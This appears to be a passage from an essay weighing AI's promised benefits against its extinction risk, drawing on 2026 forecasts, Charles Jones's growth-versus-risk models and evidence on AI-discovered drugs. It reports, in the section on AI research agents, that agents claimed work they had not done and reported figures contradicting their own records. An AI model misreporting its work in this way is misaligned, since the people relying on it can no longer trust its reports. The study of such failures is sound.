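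The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, had an even quicker miss. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists have raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact since 2025, and that most experts who took part in both surveys now think the most likely outcome by 2040 is a technology on the scale of electricity. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it comes this century, was still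 2050. That is much later than the two to three years Hassabis now gives, though the institute's definition is demanding and also limits the cost.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of the same rank as the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great advances, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, Todd counted hundreds of important open problems that AI had solved. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*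 (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

People have been slower to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran his own successful checks and began a guide for readers, with help from three AI systems. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long but did not yet prove the central inequality in terms people could follow.

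All this raises c, and with it the stakes on both sides, but it doesn't vindicate the case for speed. The forecasts Todd scored are mostly about test scores and revenue, and none is about cures or living standards. The closest he comes is noting that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Company leaders have earned some trust in their forecasts of what their systems will be able to do, but they have had much less opportunity to earn it on what those abilities will do for patients.

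### Fast machines and slow institutions

A more current skepticism accepts that AI is progressing rapidly but doubts how quickly it will change anything. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. They are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics share that picture and therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people, in their account, treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the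 Effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had worked out much of this earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, rejecting both utopian and dystopian views that treat it as something like a separate species. Many readers thought they were predicting that the technology would disappoint. When OpenAI's GPT-5 let people down in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that people who came around to their view because of the model might not have understood that view. Their doubt was mainly about bottlenecks, so neither a weak model nor the proofs of 2026 are much evidence for or against it.

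They do see one limit in the technology itself, a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by having a computer check millions of attempts. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research question, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good, and experts may disagree about the answer.

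*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for the chasm. The researchers gave each of two AI agents the central question from a different unpublished machine learning paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the same faults the human authors later found, the agents added caveats and carried on. A run with a different company's model had similar results.

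Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. But larger tests point the same way. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the minimum conditions for the follow-ups. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed Welleck's integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement.

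METR found something similar in November, when its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the full title of METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so it is hard to be sure where the limit lies. Ordinary office work seems to fall somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried AI on Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65 percent. An earlier, smaller attempt by one of their colleagues had failed on every task.

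A model with poor judgment can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But the finding is consistent with the failed papers, because a laboratory that already knows what it wants to build can benefit from a model that does engineering work without tiring.

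The cancelling argument works only if the chasm between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones affects benefits and harms equally. It is easy to check whether an AI has broken into a computer, but hard to check whether it has chosen the right theory of Alzheimer's disease to spend five years on. If AI keeps improving mainly at easily checked tasks, some harms will arrive at a lower level of ability than the largest medical benefits, and doubt about AI's capabilities will no longer reduce both equally. Taking over a country, however, is about as open-ended as a task can be, and today's agents can't reliably keep to a page limit. The chasm therefore makes misuse look nearer relative to the benefits, but does this less for scenarios in which AI acts against everyone.

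Slow institutions may protect people too. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt AI, its patients miss the benefits during that time but also avoid the AI's mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available whatever anyone does, so they put more weight on making society resilient and on reforms, such as faster drug testing, that would let people get the benefits. They don't conclude that developers should slow down. In the formula's terms, they would rather raise q and lower x than argue about c.

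### Doubting one side and not the other

People hold all four combinations of belief about benefits and dangers, and whether a combination is consistent depends mostly on which danger they mean.

Some people doubt both the benefits and the risks. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the panic over rogue synthetic minds and the utopian hype rest on the same broken metaphors. This position is consistent, and close to the cancelling argument. Others believe in both the benefits and the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is associated with the view, as Prospect magazine describes it, that AI could make people almost unbelievably prosperous and healthy while having unknowable and dangerous goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as a sign that AI may soon be improving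 itself, and thinks that if this happens so quickly, it will probably kill everyone. He and Kokotajlo largely agree with Amodei about c but think x is much higher.

People can consistently doubt AI's benefits and fear its harms if the harms they fear don't depend on the abilities they doubt. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, accuses the political left of treating AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. That criticism would be fair to someone who said both that AI will never match a competent researcher and that it will outwit humanity. But few people who fear extinction think so little of the technology, and most critics who do are worried about something else. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) called the dominant vision of AI "both unproductive and dangerous". The danger it described was the concentration of power and money in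 an engineering elite, and a company can gain power over people even with a mediocre system if they come to depend on it.

Some harms grow as the technology gets worse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "AI" has been a marketing term since the 1950s and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She lists software that purports to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal among the products sold as AI. If the police believe such software, innocent people suffer because it doesn't work. Someone who doubts AI's abilities for Bender's reasons should expect more of this harm and fewer cures to weigh against it.

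The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a well-known example of the reverse. In 2023 he wrote that AI would save the world, and dismissed the idea that it would decide to kill humanity as a category error, because software is not alive and wants nothing. These views are consistent, since great ability doesn't imply a wish to use it against people. But his dismissal amounts to a claim that x is low, which needs its own evidence. It also covers only harms that the AI itself would have to want. Anyone who expects millions of AI biologists to cure cancer still has to explain what would stop one from designing a pathogen at a customer's request.

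## What if AI raises economic growth less than promised?

The calculations so far measured AI's benefits in years of life. The other large promise is wealth, which is harder to weigh against a danger because money and deaths are measured in different units. Economists usually compare them by looking at how much money people will give up to lower their own chance of dying. The growth economist Charles Jones used that measure in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024) to calculate how much extinction risk faster growth would justify.

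### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, a society can leave an AI on or switch it off. While the AI is on, consumption per person (roughly, what each person spends on goods and services) grows by g a year, and each year the AI has a chance d of killing everyone. Once the society switches it off, consumption stays at the level it has reached. The only decision is how many years to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that the growth and danger from all those years arrive at once.

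Suppose people are deciding whether to add one more year. It would raise their consumption by the fraction g from then on, and it would expose them to a chance d of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worth having as long as

d × v < g

so the society should stop once v exceeds g/d. The number of people and the length of the future drop out, because they multiply both sides equally.

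The AI is eventually stopped because v rises as people get richer. Each further dollar adds less to their lives, but they would still lose everything they already enjoy if they died. For the United States today, Jones starts from about $10 million, a figure economists often use for the value of the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

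If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/d is 10, so people should run it until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v equals 6 + ln C, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when C is about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1 percent a year is 67 percent. So people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. (American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.)

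Jones works out only the case of 10 percent growth, but his formula makes it easy to try others. With logarithmic utility, the best number of years is

1/d − 6/g

At 10 percent growth this is 100 − 60, or 40 years. At 7 percent it is about 14 years, and at 6 percent it is zero. At 5 percent, a year of life is worth more than g/d, so people should never switch the AI on. Growth three percentage points below a 10 percent forecast cuts the time the AI should run by almost two-thirds, and growth four points below cuts it to zero.

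One parameter describes how fast extra consumption loses value. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility, and a higher number means the value falls faster. When it equals 2, v rises linearly with consumption (v = 7C − 1) and reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer.

| Growth with AI (1% yearly risk) | Logarithmic utility | Parameter of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | never |
| 7% | 14 years, 13% total risk | 1.9 years, 2% total risk |
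| 10% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 30% | 80 years, 55% total risk | 5 years, 5% total risk |

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), gives about 1.5 as the value that people's measured choices imply. With 10 percent growth, that value would justify eight years and a total risk of 8 percent.

These figures depend on a risk that Jones calls "completely made up". If it were 2 percent a year instead of 1, people should leave the AI off even at 10 percent growth. The figures also assume average American consumption. A person who lives on half as much values a year of life less relative to consumption. With a parameter of 2 and 5 percent growth, that person should want about 11 years of AI, if the growth reaches them. For this reason, Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than rich people.

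### Why huge promises count for little

In the last row of the table, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent doubles the running time with logarithmic utility, but adds only about six months with a parameter of 2.

With a parameter of 2, the well-being from a year of life is 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption relative to today's level. Today's consumption gives 6, twice as much gives 6.5, and infinite consumption gives 7. Because this utility function is bounded, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only one-sixth better, and the first doubling of consumption provides half of that improvement. People should therefore refuse a risk of extinction above one in seven, even if the gamble offered infinite wealth immediately and forever and the alternative were today's consumption forever. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain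 death for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, as most people probably would.

If utility is bounded, the case for speed depends less on the most extravagant forecasts. Someone who accepts a bound can believe Amodei's dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth in developing countries without concluding that growth in a rich country justifies much danger. But a low ceiling on utility may understate AI's benefits. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that a person with infinite money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are more medicines, foods and devices to buy. If AI invents new kinds of goods, it could raise the ceiling as well as move people toward it. The values Jones uses come from what Americans will pay to avoid risks now, so they are weak evidence of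 what goods that nobody has seen would be worth.

Doubt about whether the growth will arrive matters more here than in Bostrom's model. Suppose AI will bring either 10 percent growth or none, and the danger is the same either way. With logarithmic utility, a 70 percent chance of 10 percent growth justifies running the AI for 14 years, the same as a certain 7 percent. If the chance is 60 percent or less, people should leave the AI off, and the cutoff is the same with a parameter of 2. Halving the expected benefit, which hardly moved Bostrom's threshold, would therefore rule out using the AI at all. In Jones's example, growth has to be more than six times the yearly risk before people should start, and 10 percent is less than twice that minimum.

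As with medicine, it matters why growth falls short. Jones, too, expects the benefits and the danger to go together. If weak AI halved both annual growth and annual risk, to 5 percent and 0.5 percent, g/d would still be 10. People should then run it for 80 years instead of 40, becoming 55 times richer as before and accepting the same total risk of one in three. So doubt about AI's capability again doesn't change how much total risk is worth accepting. But the running time falls sharply when something outside AI holds back growth without reducing the danger.

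### Growth that would come anyway

Jones's simplest model favors AI by assuming that there is no growth without it. Houlden instead lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility (a parameter of 1.01), 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, this change cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With a parameter of 2 or 3, people should no longer use the AI at all.

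Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI because it reduces what AI adds, from ten percentage points to eight, and makes the future that people risk by using AI richer. With a 5 percent discount rate on future well-being, AI must bring growth of at least 8.4 percent for any use to be worthwhile in his version with logarithmic utility, up from 6 percent in the original. At 7 percent growth, the optimal period of AI use therefore falls from 14 years to zero.

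Houlden also considers a pause before the AI is first used, during which safety research lowers its yearly risk. He assumes 30 percent growth and a risk that starts at 1 percent a year. A six-month pause that cuts the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent raises expected well-being only if extra consumption keeps most of its value and either the discount rate is low or the cut in risk is the larger one. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable. Unless these conditions are met, people lose more from the delay in growth than they gain in safety.

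He then lets people choose how long to pause, and the risk falls for as long as they wait. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years with nearly logarithmic utility, which would cut the yearly risk to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. With a parameter of 2 or 3, he mistakenly found that people shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 he added a note saying that his program had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in those cases.

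The corrected answer makes more sense, because people with a parameter of 2 gain little from growth and so lose little by waiting for it, and they can run a safer AI for longer. With his formulas, a 2 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause for them is about 14 years. That pause gains them nearly twice as much as starting at once, with both compared to never using AI. Anyone who relied on the original table would have concluded that the people most cautious about extinction have the least reason to pause.

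### Growth compared with longer lives

In Jones's fuller model, people choose once between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year. Adopting AI carries an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. People also discount future well-being by 1 percent a year.

With a parameter of 2, a future in which consumption grows at rate g has a value of

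7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the discount rate plus the death rate, or 2 percent. Without AI this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. With 10 percent growth it is about 342. People should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. An AI that also halved the death rate would lower r to 1.5 percent and increase the first term, 7/r, from 350 to 467. No amount of growth can do that, because growth affects only the second term.

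The table gives the risk threshold for several growth rates. Jones calculated the last two rows, and the other rows come from applying his formula to slower growth.

| Growth with AI | Parameter of 1.01 | Parameter of 2 | Parameter of 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 3.5% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 27% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.2% | 28% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 29% |
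| Infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, growth hardly matters. An AI that halved the death rate and did nothing for the economy would justify a risk of 26 percent, and infinite wealth would add only four points. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both affect how long people live, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra dollars. Someone who discounts by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying values the rest of life as much as 50 undiscounted years. Halving the chance of dying raises this to about 67 years, so that person should accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death in exchange, even if they place no value on money.

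Halving the death rate is a demanding assumption, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But the table shows that, for people whose well-being is bounded, prosperity alone can justify a risk of only a few percent, and that justifying risks near Bostrom's thresholds requires medical gains.

Caring more about the future widens the gap. When Jones lowers the discount rate until distant years count almost fully, the threshold for infinite wealth drops from 7 to 3 percent, but the threshold for infinite wealth with a halved death rate rises to 91 percent. The second threshold rises partly because his planner adds up everyone's well-being, and fewer deaths mean a larger population in all later years. harsimony calculates that if AI doubled the rate of population growth from 1 to 2 percent, the tolerable risk would be 52 percent for a planner who simply adds up lives, and 8 percent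 for one who is very averse to gambling with the size of the population. These figures differ because of an ethical assumption, which growth forecasts can't settle.

### What economists expect

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known low one. He counted the tasks that AI could profitably take over within about ten years and estimated how much businesses would save on them. He found that AI would add around 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that doesn't come from extra workers and machines, or less than one percent over a decade. If growth in living standards rose permanently by this amount, the threshold in Jones's fuller model would be about 0.13 percent with a parameter of 2.

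Economists disputed the figure almost at once. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different assumptions about which tasks AI could do and how many firms would adopt it, and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to a review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a model of the whole economy and got 0.25 to 0.6. These calculations are now mainly of historical interest because they drew on judgments about the models of the time, such as GPT-4, which could help with many tasks but could not finish a day's work alone. They also estimate what AI saves on existing work, so they mostly leave out what it might discover.

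In standard growth theory, living standards in the long run depend on how many people are looking for new ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea, unlike a machine. The supply of researchers grows slowly because the population does. Theories of explosive growth hold that if AI could do research, a richer economy could build more AI systems to do it, and these would find more ideas and make the economy richer still. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. In 2021, Tom Davidson tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance that growth would exceed 30 percent a year for at least a decade this century.

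Opponents of a pause use these models directly. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI would come to supply nearly all growth, so stopping it now would resemble stopping electricity in 1880. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to. Jones (2025) showed in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and that the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change that rate much. Growth would presumably have slowed without electricity, so a halt in 1880 would have been very harmful. But electricity kept growth going at 2 percent, and in Jones's models AI has to do far more than that to justify a substantial risk of extinction.

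He attributes a slow response to what he and others call weak links. Production requires many different tasks, and doing some of them extremely well is of limited use while others stay slow. Computers, for example, have become vastly cheaper and more numerous, yet their share of American output has fallen from about 3 percent to 2 percent in 25 years, because spending goes to whatever remains scarce.

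Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) quantify the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They first suppose that AI does all the work of today's software at unlimited speed and no cost. Since software is about 2 percent of the economy, output would rise by about 2 percent or less. Even if AI did the same for all the thinking work people do at computers, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research tasks.

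In a simulation where automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, economic growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In another, where every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in that simulation become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

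The two economists regard these as extremes and expect something in between. Their estimates are also less precise than they look. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If it overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also warn that the numbers in the draft may change. Even so, their main historical finding supports people who fear a slowdown. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth, by the central estimate.

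Critics mostly dispute how fast automation will proceed and how much weak links, or bottlenecks, will limit growth. An investor's blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its writer thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. The disagreement is hard to settle from history because no earlier technology, such as a faster loom, could work on the remaining bottlenecks by itself. An AI that ran a laboratory and designed the robots for it would be doing that.

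Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private medium-term forecasts are typically around 2 percent.

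On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They were also asked to suppose that progress would be rapid, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical work and compressing years of research into months or days. In that scenario, the median economist expected economic growth of 3.5 percent. That would be high by recent standards, but the United States grew about as fast after the Second World War.

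The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how capable AI would become. This fits the forecasting record. The mathematical results of 2026 came after the survey closed and might have changed estimates of AI progress, but they would do less to change the mind of someone who already accepted rapid progress and still forecast 3.5 percent growth.

These forecasts roughly match the second and third rows of the table above if normal growth is 2 percent. The match is loose because the survey asked about total output, while Jones's model is about consumption per person. With a parameter of 2 and no medical gains, growth at economists' central forecast would justify accepting an extinction risk of about 0.8 percent, and growth at their forecast for rapid progress would justify about 2 percent. Most people who worry about extinction think the risk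 is higher than that.

### What present growth can show

Even if AI is starting to make workers more productive, the effect would be hard to see in national statistics. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth adds about 0.5 percent to output after a year, and ordinary booms, slumps and revisions to the figures are often larger. Karger and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to March 2026 and found signs of effects on some groups of workers, but concluded that any effect on the whole economy was hard to separate from its usual fluctuations.

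A strong year for output would not prove that AI is making workers more productive, because building a data center counts as output that year whether or not the AI inside ever helps anyone produce more. Output per hour of work is a better measure, but it can understate the gains at first. Firms that adopt a new technology have to retrain staff and redesign their work, which takes time and money and produces little that statisticians count. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity can dip before it rises.

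Long-run forecasts are even harder to check. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns, growth either explodes or falls to about 0.5 percent, depending on whether machines can eventually do every task. The two versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody can tell from output figures for 2026 or 2036 which one is under way. The simulation in which all machines improve like computers is much easier to test, because if growth is still near 2 percent in 2030, it will have been wrong, at least about the timing.

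People who expect large gains reply that benefits always lag investment. Jones notes that electricity and computers did take decades to raise output, because factories and offices had to change before they could use them well. He expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his latest article, reports a similar view, with rapid progress in AI but only modest effects on growth in the medium term.

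So weak growth now is poor evidence against large gains later. But supporters of this reply rarely mention that delaying the gains lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for them. Late growth is worth less because people discount the future and because ordinary growth will already have made them richer. Suppose AI leaves growth at 2 percent for 20 years and then lifts it to 10 percent, while people face the whole risk of extinction at the start. In Jones's fuller model, the threshold for acceptable risk then falls from 4.9 percent to a little over 2 percent with a parameter of 2, and from 35 percent to 26 percent with a parameter of 1.01.

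The danger may not lag in the same way. A business needs every link in its chain to work before it benefits from AI, while an attacker needs to break only one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at writing software, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab long before slower parts of the economy let it raise growth. In the stopping rule, weak links would then lower g and bring d forward. If a society waited for growth to appear in the statistics before deciding how much risk to accept, it might already have taken most of that risk.

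## How likely are the promised medical breakthroughs, and how soon?

In Jones's model, people whose well-being has a ceiling should accept far more risk for longer lives than for unlimited wealth. The case for developing AI faster therefore rests mainly on medicine, where it has delivered little so far. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

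In August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, quotes him adding that this is "totally on us". The admission is consistent with his forecast, because the compressed century he predicts starts only once powerful AI exists. But since there are no cures to point to yet, the forecast rests on an argument about how people make and test medicines.

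### Finding a target and a molecule

A new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then adjust it until it seems strong and safe enough to try in people. AI has shortened this stage more than any other. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find both targets and molecules, takes 13 months on average from starting a project to choosing a candidate for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years, according to the company's own figures in *AI Meets IPF*. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the work before human trials at about 18 months for the company's leading drug, rentosertib, compared with a typical four or five years.

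Predicting the shapes of proteins, as Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold does, is a good example of a biological problem that suits AI. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers had taken about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. As Transformer explains, DeepMind could train the program on the Protein Data Bank, a large and tidy collection of known structures. DeepMind also knew what form an answer should take, and biologists already had ways to check it.

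Cancer is a much less convenient problem for AI. The word covers more than 200 diseases, and a treatment could be anything from a pill to a living cell. Much of the necessary data doesn't exist. For instance, measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can follow the same tumor cells while they become resistant to a drug. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says that researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean it up, or even whether they can. Some companies now run experiments mainly to produce better data for AI. The new data should help more with questions that a machine can test on hundreds of tissue samples at once than with diseases that take decades to develop.

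David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned human language instead. He added that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problems in drug discovery. Angelo (2026) reports in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that Ricks expects more from narrow models, each built for one kind of prediction.

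Ricks was speaking in early 2026, and the first part of his complaint soon became outdated. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is useful because a laboratory can make a few hundred designs and keep the ones that work.

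But binding only means that a protein sticks to its target. The protein might still break down in the bloodstream or provoke the immune system, and blocking the target might do nothing for the disease. OpenAI's result is promising but several steps short of helping a patient. The second part of Ricks's complaint also still applies, since designing a binder solves one more of the thousand problems he described.

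### How AI's drugs do in trials

Even if AI made drug discovery instant, most of the wait for a new drug would remain. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* reports that a promising molecule takes over 12 years to reach approval. Trials and review take up most of that time, and *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. An AI that did everything else overnight would save roughly four years.

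Trials might still go better if AI produced better drugs. The main evidence is a Boston Consulting Group analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages.

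| Phase | What it tests | Usual success rate | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | 52% | 21 of 24 (about 87%) |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 3, then review | Whether it beats the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | about 54% | too few to say |

*Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* also gives the usual rates for the first two phases. The 54 percent in the last row follows from the overall success rate it reports, 8.1 percent.

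*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies process it. Phase 2 trials test the theory that acting on the molecule's target relieves the disease. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and processes well, but no one has yet shown that it chooses better targets. This fits the available data, which cover molecules far better than they cover how diseases unfold.

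Even the phase 1 advantage is open to dispute. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, some critics say that most AI projects have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely to begin with. The market research firm PitchBook views the phase 2 figure more favorably, comparing the 40 percent with a current industry average of 29 percent, as reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Analysts who use an older average of about 40 percent see no improvement. Ten drugs are too few to settle the question, because with four successes the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent. The true rate could therefore be less than half the current average or more than double it.

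If drugs developed with AI keep their phase 1 success rate and do no better than other drugs afterwards, the chance that a drug entering trials is approved would rise from 8.1 percent to about 13.6 percent. Companies would get about two-thirds more medicines from the same number of drugs entering trials, though each would take as long to test as before. Boston Consulting Group also judged the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket.

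Several AI drugs have already failed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts that developers dropped DSP-1181, a candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase 1 even though it looked safe. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Schrödinger stopped testing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. Most drug candidates fail, so these cases aren't evidence that AI drugs are worse than others.

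### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI's abilities, because Insilico used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and patients survive an average of only three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. Existing drugs slow the scarring but can't stop it.

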